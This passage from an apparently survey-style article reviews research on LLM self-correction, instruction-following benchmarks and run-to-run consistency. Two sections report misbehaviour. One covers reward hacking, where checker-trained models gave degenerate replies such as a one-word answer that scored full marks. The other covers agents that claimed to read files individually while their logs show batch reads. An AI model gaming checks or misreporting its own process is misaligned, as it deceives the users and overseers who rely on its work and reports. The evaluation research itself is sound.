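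Silver and colleagues and Tsui report similar measurements but interpret them differently. The five non-reasoning models that Silver and colleagues tested averaged 23% on GSM8K with a planted error, compared with 18% in Tsui's version. Silver and colleagues, struck that models recover at all without special training, describe the correction as robust, whereas Tsui compares it with how well models handle a user's mistake and describes a systematic blind spot. The strongest evidence for robust correction comes from the two largest non-reasoning models, which got more than half of the MATH-500 problems right despite the error.

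In both studies, reasoning models recovered well from errors. DeepSeek R1 lost only 7 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH-500. In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning that they recovered better from errors in their own text. Qwen3-14B can run with or without extended reasoning, which allows a comparison within a single model. Its average accuracy across the three datasets was 11.7% without extended reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" without extended reasoning raised accuracy to 86.8%. On these problems, the reasoning mode seems to help mostly by making the model recheck its work.

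Gemini Pro had already worked through its answers at length, which left less for a separate review to do. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason it gained so little from revision on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam.

### How far planted errors resemble natural ones

A planted error can be easier for a model to catch than one it made itself. A model that has just written "1.5" would be unlikely to write "15" next, so a planted "15" may stand out. Silver and colleagues raise this as a limitation.

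Planted text can also make correction harder. QwQ scored 66.4% on GSM8K when it had written the opening that contained the error, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. QwQ seems to start its usual self-questioning only in text that resembles its own style. R1's scores were similar in the two cases (89.3% and 87.0%).

Tsui tested the blind spot on natural errors by collecting mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presenting each one as if it came from the user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, far below the 62% to 91% that models caught when the errors attributed to the user were planted. The natural errors were a hard sample because the models had already missed all of them, and Tsui treats the figures as a minimum for how many errors the models could have caught. The 64.5% blind spot is good evidence that a mechanism exists,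 but it isn't an estimate of how often a model overlooks a natural mistake it could have fixed.

### Detecting, locating and correcting

A model that fails to repair an answer may have missed the error, looked for it in the wrong place, or found it but been unable to fix it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tries to test error detection, localisation and correction separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. To test detection, Li asked each model whether its own wrong solutions were correct. In a separate test of correction, Li asked the model to fix them. To study localisation, Li had the model name the faulty step and then gave it that step as a hint.

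| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected. Asking a model to check and correct its answer makes it work through the problem again, so it can reach the right answer without identifying the error in its first attempt. GPT-3.5's high detection rate may not show that it can tell wrong solutions from right ones, because the test contained only wrong solutions and a model that called everything wrong would score 100%.

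Li's other conclusions have weaker support. The paper proposes that stronger models make deeper errors that resist correction, because DeepSeek had the best accuracy and the lowest correction rate. But that rate is 5 out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The abstract also reports that hints harmed every model, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8. The other two models may have done worse because their hints were wrong, since a model that misidentifies the faulty step then looks for the error in the wrong place. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) reports that Tyen and colleagues had found that models could correct errors when given the true location.

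The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in January 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The three-way split is still useful because the remedies differ. A model that can't detect its errors needs a better check, while one that detects them but can't fix them needs more knowledge or a better method.

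### Format repair that counts as self-correction

Chen and colleagues are mainly concerned that a model's second response can score higher than its first simply because the first left out the final answer. An automatic checker marks a response wrong if it can't find a final answer in the text. This can happen when the model runs out of tokens before it gets to the answer, or copies a placeholder such as "<answer>" from the instructions instead of filling it in. If the model then writes the answer down during the review, the score counts this as a corrected error.

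Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and runs out of space before finishing the other 100. If the review lets it finish those 100, and 70 are right, accuracy rises from 70% to 77%. The apparent fix rate is 70 out of 300, or 23%, although the model hasn't changed any answer it had already given.

Models reach the token limit before giving a final answer often enough to matter. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave three Qwen models a limit of 2,048 tokens on competition mathematics, and 49 of 450 outputs were cut off before a final answer. With the same limit on multiple-choice science questions, none were. Two DeepSeek models had 5 of 300 mathematics outputs cut off in this way, and none when the limit was 8,192 tokens.

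Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy after review into the effect of changed answers, measured on questions where the checker could read both the original and revised answers, and a format effect, measured on questions where it could read only one. They tested Qwen and Gemma models with up to 12 billion parameters. Among the 12 combinations of model and task with a meaningful number of unreadable answers, the format effect was generally larger. It could also raise or lower measured accuracy. Reviewing seemed to do harm with prompts that often led to cut-off revisions, but seemed to help with repaired prompts for the same models and tasks. The effect of changed answers stayed small throughout.

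A readable second answer might still reflect a real change in the model's answer, so they forced the models to give a short, valid answer from the reasoning they had already written, both before and after revision. Using the forced answers removed a median of 71% of the difference between the apparent effect and the effect among readable answers. Forcing an answer introduces a new prompt, so the test can't prove that the model had already chosen that answer, but it suggests that most of the apparent self-correction was the models fixing the format of their answers.

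In a smaller check on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, revision raised accuracy by up to 27.5 points. The entire net gain came from questions where the original or revised answer was unreadable. Four of those five combinations had more unreadable answers than the study's own quality rule allowed, which weakens this result.

These findings cast some doubt on the gains in Stav and colleagues' tests, because counting right and wrong answers doesn't show whether a model repaired its argument or only the format. They don't refute the SAT results, since Chen and colleagues didn't test a task that easy to check.

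A model could in theory avoid lowering its accuracy by revising only the answers it rates as likely to be wrong. At the earlier rates, revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers it is applied to and spoils 5% of the right ones, so a model that starts at 90% accuracy loses 1.5 points by revising everything. If it revised only 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, it would gain about 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues found almost no opportunity for such gains. The smallest models they tested changed many answers but couldn't identify which ones needed changing, and the larger models hardly changed any. Selective revision looked marginally worthwhile for only one combination of model and task, and the gain on held-out questions was negligible.

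### What else the extra computation could buy

A model that answers, reviews its answer and answers again uses about three times as much computation as one that answers once. A fair comparison is with another method that uses the same amount of computation, such as taking several independent answers and choosing the most common one.

Huang and colleagues compared debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with a simple majority vote. On GSM8K, debate raised accuracy from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0%, using nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The gain from debate came from having more answers to choose from, and the copies' criticism of one another added nothing beyond what a vote would have.

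Stav and colleagues compare revision only with a single answer, so the same objection applies to their gains. For SAT, the natural comparison would be to generate two or three solutions, substitute each into the formula and keep one that satisfies it.

### When the feedback is exact

When outside feedback identifies a model's errors, the remaining question is whether the model can fix them. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with 19 models and three kinds of writing task. The first required an exact word count and certain fixed phrases. The second required particular words, often in particular positions. The third set the number of sentences and also forbade certain words or limited sentence length. After each draft, a program listed every remaining error, and the model had up to eight revisions to meet all the requirements.

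The program also stopped the process at the first correct draft, so no model could go on to make it wrong. The answer key provided the same protection in the early studies, but here the protection is legitimate because a real application can also count words.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
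| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

These figures include first drafts that needed no revision. The best two models come close to solving short text tasks with exact feedback. Among the weaker models, size is a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B did far better on exact length than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. Better first drafts don't explain such differences. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen3 14B the same starting drafts, all written by Qwen, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%.

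In 84.8% of the failed exact-length runs, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly, although the program's feedback gave the number of words to add or remove. In a separate test of single revisions, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20.

Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the context helped models break out of the loop much more often than it helped them finish the task. In a set of stuck Llama runs, it raised the chance of escaping repetition at the next step by 42 percentage points, but raised the final success rate by only 11 points, to 21.7%. A test that scored only whether the next revision was different, or even better, would have greatly overstated the benefit.

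### From revising text to undoing actions

All these experiments concern text, which a model can rewrite any number of times. An agent that has booked the restaurant for the wrong night has a harder job, because it has to cancel the booking, make a new one and tell anyone who received the wrong date. The cancellation may cost €50, or the right night may now be full. Jiang and colleagues note that their results don't cover changing environments like this one.

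The same methods would work for an agent that books restaurants, with some changes. A tester could start the agent just after a wrong booking, show it the restaurant's confirmation and let it continue. The score should come from the reservation system, because an agent might apologise and book the right night without cancelling the wrong one. Some runs should start from a correct booking, to measure how often the agent cancels a booking it should have kept.

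## Testing whether a model obeys the constraints it is given

A program can check some constraints, such as a word limit on a confirmation, by counting the words. People also ask for things a program can't judge, such as a friendly tone, and for things that leave no trace in the final message, such as checking the calendar before searching for a restaurant.

### IFEval and its four scores

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of constraint compliance. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one to three constraints, such as avoiding commas, writing a set number of bullet points or using a keyword a certain number of times. The constraints come from a list of 25 types, all of which code can check.

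Constraints drawn at random can clash, for instance when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. Zhou, Lu and colleagues used a language model to find illogical prompts and reword the rest, then checked every prompt by hand. The rewording makes it harder for a model to score well just by knowing one phrasing. (IFEval++ tests whether a model still complies when the same prompt is reworded.)

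IFEval reports one score per constraint and one per prompt. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, write the two scores as follows, where $c_i$ is 1 if the reply meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{per constraint} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad \text{per prompt} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

Suppose the dinner agent books a table at €230 and confirms in 40 words. It scores 1/2 by the first formula and 0 by the second. An agent that books at €180 and confirms in 70 words gets the same two scores, although most users would much prefer a long message to overspending. Zhang and colleagues object to averages because replies that fail in different ways can have the same average.

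In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of IFEval's constraints and satisfied 76.9% of its prompts in full. Google's PaLM 2 S managed 55.8% and 43.1%.

Those are strict scores, meaning that the checker ran on each reply exactly as the model wrote it. This can be unfair when, for example, a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, because the formatting marks stop the text from matching. The loose check therefore tries the original reply and seven variants, which remove the formatting marks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. The reply passes if any version passes, so a loose score is never lower than a strict one. With loose checking, GPT-4's per-prompt score rose to 79.3% and PaLM 2 S's to about 47%.

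If the agent writes "Here is your booking confirmation:" above a 48-word message, the whole reply has 53 words and fails the strict check for the 50-word limit. The loose check drops the first line, counts 48 words and passes the reply, which seems right if the user wants to forward the message.

But suppose the confirmation has 70 words, and its first line uses 25 of them for the restaurant, the date and the time. The loose check drops that line too, counts 45 words and passes a reply that is too long. Zhou, Lu and colleagues warn about this error in word-count checks and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. The error affects only maximum lengths, since deleting lines can't help a reply reach a minimum.

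The right checker also depends on the language. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces might count a long Chinese sentence as one word. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, counts characters in Chinese and words in English.

### How failures compound

If a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, it meets all $n$ constraints with probability $p^n$. When $p$ is 95%, the model meets all of them 86% of the time with three constraints, 60% with ten and 13% with forty. A model that reliably meets single constraints will therefore break at least one in most instructions with many constraints.

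Real failures are rarely independent, because some share a cause. A reply that runs out of tokens, for example, may lose its last bullet point, its postscript and its required closing phrase at once. If all ten constraints always failed together, a model that met each one 95% of the time would also meet all ten 95% of the time.

Other constraints conflict, so a model may meet one by breaking another. For example, a 50-word limit makes it harder to list the dietary needs of eight guests. If a prompt has ten constraints, each with a 5% failure rate, and no two failures ever fall in the same reply, half of the replies will contain a failure. A per-constraint score of 95% can therefore mean that anywhere from 50% to 95% of ten-constraint replies are fully correct, so testers have to measure that share directly.

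The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same as the list of constraints grows. For weaker models it doesn't, as LIFT-Bench later found.

### Why IFEval lost its force

By 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) attribute these high scores to overfitting. Developers commonly generate training examples to improve how well models follow constraints, and at least one, Nvidia, described building them from IFEval's own constraint types.

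The replacement benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

That drop alone doesn't prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints, and balancing statements against questions is harder than leaving out commas. A training experiment gives better evidence. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, built training data from 433 of IFEval's prompts and kept 108 for testing. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 71.2% to 90.7% on the held-out IFEval prompts but only from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench, so most of the improvement didn't carry over to unfamiliar constraints.

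What a model learns can be narrow even within one type of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of, for example, 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It did worse than a model trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, or better.

### Constraints on part of a text

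IFEval and IFBench apply every constraint to the whole reply. People who request longer documents often want a constraint to apply to only one part, such as a summary in French or a table in the third section. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) introduces LIFT-Bench, a benchmark for such constraints. Most of its 784 tasks give an outline and attach constraints to its sections. A few have no outline, and their constraints apply to the whole text.

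A program checks matters such as language, capital letters and word frequency. A model judge checks content, for example whether a section on ice hockey covers the first official tournament. The score is a weighted share of constraints met, and following the outline makes up a tenth of it where there is one. These are the averages for 8 of the 17 models, over eight runs per task:

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole text | Average of the two |
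|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 84% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 71% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 66% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 71% | 65% |

The absolute figures are probably too high, because in a check against human labels the judge accepted 45 of 78 replies that people had rejected. They also measure compliance with each constraint separately. GPT-5.5 scored 91% on the long documents with the most constraints. At that rate, if failures are independent, only about 6% of documents with 30 constraints would meet all of them.

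The low scores on whole-text constraints are surprising, since those tasks have far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model but one did significantly worse on the whole-text version.

How they built the tasks may be part of the reason. They relied on each type of constraint to avoid contradictions and didn't check a task's constraints against one another. One section in their example must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times, which is possible but awkward. Ten constraints on one text form 45 pairs that could conflict in this way, while the same ten spread evenly over five sections form only five pairs.

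LIFT-Bench can also be used to test whether a long list of constraints makes each one harder to meet. Goldstein and colleagues held the number of constraints on a section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document, in up to three steps. With each step, the section's score fell by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3. For a weak model, then, multiplying a success rate measured on short lists would overestimate its success on long ones.

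### Long instructions for agents

Agents often work from long instructions that a developer wrote in advance. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on 707 such instructions from 50 real applications, with an average of 1,717 tokens and 11.9 constraints each. Some constraints apply only under a condition, as in "if the bill exceeds €150, ask for approval", and others govern how the agent uses its tools. Models had difficulty with both kinds and did worse on longer instructions. The best model satisfied every constraint in fewer than 30% of the instructions.

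*SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, May 2026) reports newer scores, including results on CFBench, a set of Chinese prompts that a model judge grades with checklists.

| Model | IFEval, per prompt (loose) | CFBench, per prompt | AgentIF, per constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 71.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| VerIF 8B | 87.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.9% | 47.0% | 54.2% |

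Even Claude Opus 4.7 broke about a third of AgentIF's constraints. If failures were independent, a model with that failure rate would perfectly follow fewer than 1% of instructions with 12 constraints. The true share is probably higher, because failures are likely to be concentrated in the hardest instructions.

The third row shows a small model that its developers trained specifically to follow instructions. On IFEval, it beat GPT-4o and came within two points of Claude Opus 4.7. But on CFBench, it trailed Claude by 30 points and did worse than the general-purpose Qwen model, so someone who chose a model by its IFEval score could choose badly.

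### Constraints that need judgement

IFEval leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because no simple program can tell whether a reply is funny. Tests that include such requests usually turn each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions for a model judge to answer. Goldstein and colleagues describe InFoBench as breaking 500 instructions into 2,250 such questions.

Imagine that the user wants a confirmation "that a new colleague could act on without asking me anything". A checklist might ask:

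- Does the message give the restaurant's name and address?
- Does it give the date and time?
- Does it explain how to report a dietary need?

A judge can answer each question by checking the message. "Is it clear and complete?" would be a poor question because it combines two requirements and leaves the judge to set the standard for both. Even good questions leave something out, since a message could pass all three and still be so curt that the new colleague feels unwelcome.

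Experts wrote the checklists for AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts with an average of 6 to 10 criteria each, and ComplexConstraints has 75 public prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. The experts' time limits how large such sets can grow. LIFT-Bench uses a language model to write the content requirements, which makes it practical to produce tens of thousands of training tasks. Zhang and colleagues use code to check what they call hard constraints, such as length and format, and a model judge to check soft ones, such as style.

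*VerIF* (2025) reports what happens when training leaves one of the two scorers out:

| Source of the training reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks and a model judge | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| Model judge only | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Code checks only | 74.7% | 59.0% |

When trained without the judge, the model scored 13 points lower on CFBench and almost 10 points lower on IFEval. Code can check every constraint in IFEval, so training with code checks alone wasn't best even for tests that code can fully score. Ren and colleagues reported a CFBench score of only 41% for a VerIF model, compared with 72% here. The base model or the judge may have differed, and CFBench scores from separate papers are a poor basis for comparing models.

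### Meeting the constraint and ruining the answer

A checker that tests only constraints can give a high score to a useless reply. This matters most when developers use the checker as a training signal, because over thousands of attempts the model can learn to satisfy the constraints without giving useful replies.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter model, this way. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which judges the general quality of replies. Their example is a request for a tiramisu recipe that doesn't use any word twice. Many models write a decent recipe but repeat words, while models trained on checkers tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward for overall quality.

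Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same kind of constraints, with a reward that depended only on the checkers. On prompts held back from training, the median reply length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of replies had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word appearing more than four times, the model replied "China" and got full marks.

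The same model didn't collapse when it trained on LIFT-Bench's companion training set, where content requirements make up most of the reward. Its median reply stayed between 389 and 534 words. Those prompts ask for documents, which are naturally longer, but a version with IFEval-style prompts didn't produce the collapse either. The topics differed, so the comparison isn't perfect. The evidence that checker-only training damages other skills is much weaker than the evidence that it causes degenerate replies. On two outside benchmarks, the model trained on checkers lost 1.8 and 0.8 points, while the one trained on the companion set gained 0.9 and 0.3.

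A benchmark that uses only these checkers would also give "China" full marks. Some evaluators add basic conditions. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a test that gives zero to any reply that is incoherent, repetitive or in the wrong language. "China" would still pass, because catching it requires measuring whether the model completed the task as well as whether it obeyed the constraints. The agent benchmarks CAR-bench and AM-Bench also deal with this distinction.

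### Constraints on how the agent works

A programmer might tell an agent to read each file before editing it. An agent that ignored this instruction could still submit the same patch as one that followed it, so an evaluator has to check the log of tool calls to tell them apart.

A simple program can check whether an agent read each file before editing it by looking for an earlier call that read the same file. The tester still has to decide what counts as reading. An agent might search a file and see only three matching lines, or edit a file that another program has changed since the agent read it. It might also print 50 files with a single command, which arguably satisfies "read each file" but not "read each file individually".

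*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, May 2026) studied the last case in 2,031 sessions across 13 experiments. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and had tools for reading them one at a time or in a batch. Shin defined the compliance gap as the difference between how often a model's text claimed to follow the procedure and how often its log showed that it had.

The models worked under four framings, with ten sessions for each combination. This is the share of files that each model read individually:

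| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 60% | 70% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 62% | 48% |

The abstract's main result is that all six models complied 0% of the time "under default framing". That framing, in the first column, is "check these files", which doesn't ask the models to read the files individually. If they received no other instruction about method, they broke no rule by using the batch tool. But the prompt may have contained such an instruction, since Shin reports that the models claimed to follow the procedure in at least 90% of these sessions. If it did, the 0% results would show that models ignore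 an instruction about method unless something else in the prompt reinforces it.

When explicitly told not to batch-read, four of the six models read between 90% and 100% of the files individually, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that AI systems promise to follow such instructions and then don't. GPT-4o and Llama did largely ignore the ban. The last column is odd because a deadline is a reason to hurry, yet Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0% to 100% when given one.

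Other experiments suggest that the behaviour is easy to change. When Shin removed the batch tool, average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%. A single mid-session correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions that used the default framing.

Compliance also varied with the procedure. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but only 4% masked personal data before analysing it, even though that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. Shin argues that training rewards detailed explanations and ignores the order of steps. The experiments didn't measure training rewards, and a simpler explanation is that the reasons are part of what the user receives, so leaving them out would make the work visibly incomplete.

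### Can a reader tell from the text?

Shin also offers two theorems. The first is that a compliance gap is inevitable when training rewards depend only on a model's text and not on its actions. Shin proves that a model that follows the procedure and one that writes the same words but skips it would get the same reward. But Shin assumes, without proving it, that training will then produce a model that takes shortcuts. The theorem also doesn't cover training that scores an agent's actions, as Shin acknowledges.

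According to the second theorem, nobody can detect the gap from text alone. The proof assumes that the part of the behaviour $B$ that the text $Y$ doesn't predict on average, $B - \mathbb{E}[B \mid Y]$, is statistically independent of the text. The conclusion that the text contains no information about this part only restates that assumption. The theorem also doesn't establish how much of the behaviour the text does predict. For example, the benchmark's files contain planted errors, and a reply that describes them correctly is evidence that the agent opened the files.

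Nine people read the text from 29 sessions and classified each session as compliant, partly compliant or falsely compliant. Their majority verdict recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions, but a group that distrusted every reply would get the same result. Language models averaged 40% to 53% correct, and the best reached 60%. Shin compares these scores with the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, although answering "compliant" every time would have scored about 52%. Neither people nor models did well, but 29 sessions are too few to show that the task is impossible.

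A test of process constraints should use the log, because an agent can write "I read every file individually" whether or not it did. This practical recommendation is sound even without the theorems. The percentages are weak evidence about current agents, since the six models were already old when the paper appeared.

### When instructions conflict

Some prompts accidentally contain contradictions, so no reply can score full marks. Pyatkin and colleagues keep a list of constraints that can't go together, and Ren and colleagues use a model to filter out conflicting instructions. Xiao and colleagues keep a prompt only if a model has produced a reply that passes every check. This guarantees that the prompt can be satisfied, but it also discards prompts that were merely too hard for that model.

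Other tests deliberately give a model conflicting instructions. Developers usually put a model's standing rules in a system message, which comes before anything the user writes, and they may train the model to give those rules priority. Shin describes work by Wallace and colleagues that trained GPT-3.5 to do this. Suppose the company's system message caps team dinners at €150 and the user allows up to €200. Booking a €180 table would obey the user but break the company's rule, which has priority. If the company's cap were €300, there would be no conflict, and the agent should keep to the user's €200. The tester has to write this order of priority into the answer key, because otherwise the €180 booking could count as either obeying or disobeying instructions.

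Models haven't always obeyed the higher-priority constraint when two conflict. Shin reports that Geng and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 20.3% of conflicts and GPT-4o in 47.0%. Where an instruction appears can matter even without a conflict. In one of Shin's own experiments, models followed an instruction 26% of the time when it appeared in a tool's description and 65% of the time when it was repeated in several places.

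Text in the material a model is given can also conflict with the user's request. Xiao and colleagues show a model an image of a printed task, such as a problem to solve, while the user asks only for a transcription. The model passes if its output differs from the printed text by less than 10%, measured by the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. It fails if it solves the problem instead, even if the solution is good.

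## Measuring consistency across repeated runs and reworded prompts

An agent asked to keep a team dinner under €200 may do so today but book a €230 table tomorrow, even if the request, the calendar and the available tables are the same. It may also book correctly for one colleague but not for another who words the same request differently. Testers measure the first problem by repeating a task unchanged and the second by rewording it.

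### Why runs differ

Even at temperature zero, rounding errors vary with how busy the server is. Rabanser and colleagues add that a chip doing many calculations in parallel doesn't always schedule them in the same order. These differences are tiny, but they are more likely to change the output of a long run. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a 50-token answer would differ about 0.5% of the time, and an agent's 5,000-token run about 39% of the time.

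Rabanser and colleagues tested reasoning models at the providers' default settings because those models don't let users set the temperature. Differences between runs of those models may therefore be partly due to random sampling.

Providers also update their models often, and an update can make an agent less consistent without changing its accuracy. Web pages and tool interfaces change too. When a tester runs a task five times in one afternoon, most of the variation will come from the model and the server, but some may come from updates if the runs are spread over two months. The tester should therefore record the date and model version of each run.

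### Counting successes over several runs

Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) credits pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, and pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who introduced τ-bench in 2024. pass^k suits τ-bench's customer-service setting because a customer has only one conversation with the agent and gains nothing if a different run would have succeeded.

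To estimate either measure, a tester runs a task $n$ times and counts the successes, $c$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the runs, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of these contain only successes. For one task, therefore,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

The simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ gives results that are too high on average. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of success has a 25% chance of succeeding twice in a row. If a tester runs it twice, the simpler method gives 1 for two successes, 0.25 for one and 0 for none, which averages to 0.375 over many such tests. The formula above gives 1, 0 and 0, which averages to the correct 0.25.

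Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks ten times. Model A solves eight of the tasks every time and never solves the other two. Model B solves each task eight times out of ten. Both have a mean success rate of 80%, so an ordinary leaderboard would show them as equal.

| Measure | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, pass^k | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model A, pass@k | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
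| Model B, pass^k | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Model B, pass@k | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, Model B's pass^3 is $\binom{8}{3}/\binom{10}{3} = 56/120$, or 0.47. Its pass@3 is 1 because it fails each task only twice, so any three runs include a success.

Which model is more useful depends on whether the results can be checked. If the tasks are to write programs and tests can identify a working one, Model B will nearly always produce one within three attempts, while Model A will never solve two of the tasks. If nobody checks the results, Model A is safer because its failures are predictable. The main results of LHAW and HiL-Bench use pass@3, so they are closer to the agents' best performance than to what a user can count on.

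### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 error-free airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Their main measure, outcome consistency, starts with the share of a task's runs that succeed, $p$. Results that are only ever 0 or 1 have a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

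$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2.$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run gives the same result, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The final score is the average over all tasks. In the example above, Model A would score 1 and Model B 0.36. With few runs, agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.20 because some tasks come out 5–0 or 4–1 by luck.

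This formula comes from the version of the paper published at ICML 2026, which credits readers with finding a mistake in the preprint's calculation. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) attributes a different formula to Rabanser and colleagues, one that divides the sample variance by $p(1-p)$ instead of by 0.25. With five runs and mixed results, that ratio is always about 5/4, so an agent that succeeds four times gets the same score as one that succeeds three times.

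Two further measures compare an agent's actions across runs, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions. Suppose the dinner agent opens the calendar, searches for restaurants and books a table in one run, but searches before opening the calendar in the next. The runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 on the first measure. They score 0.33 on the second because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three.

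Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls to outside services. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, average these ratios, and convert the average $v$ into a score with $e^{-v}$. If runs cost €0.10 on average with a standard deviation of €0.05, and the other resources vary by the same proportion, the score is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61.

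Outcome consistency was low for all the models, meaning that agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They were much better at choosing the same types of action than at taking them in the same order. Their use of resources varied most on GAIA, where web searches can go in many directions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

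### Reliability and accuracy over time

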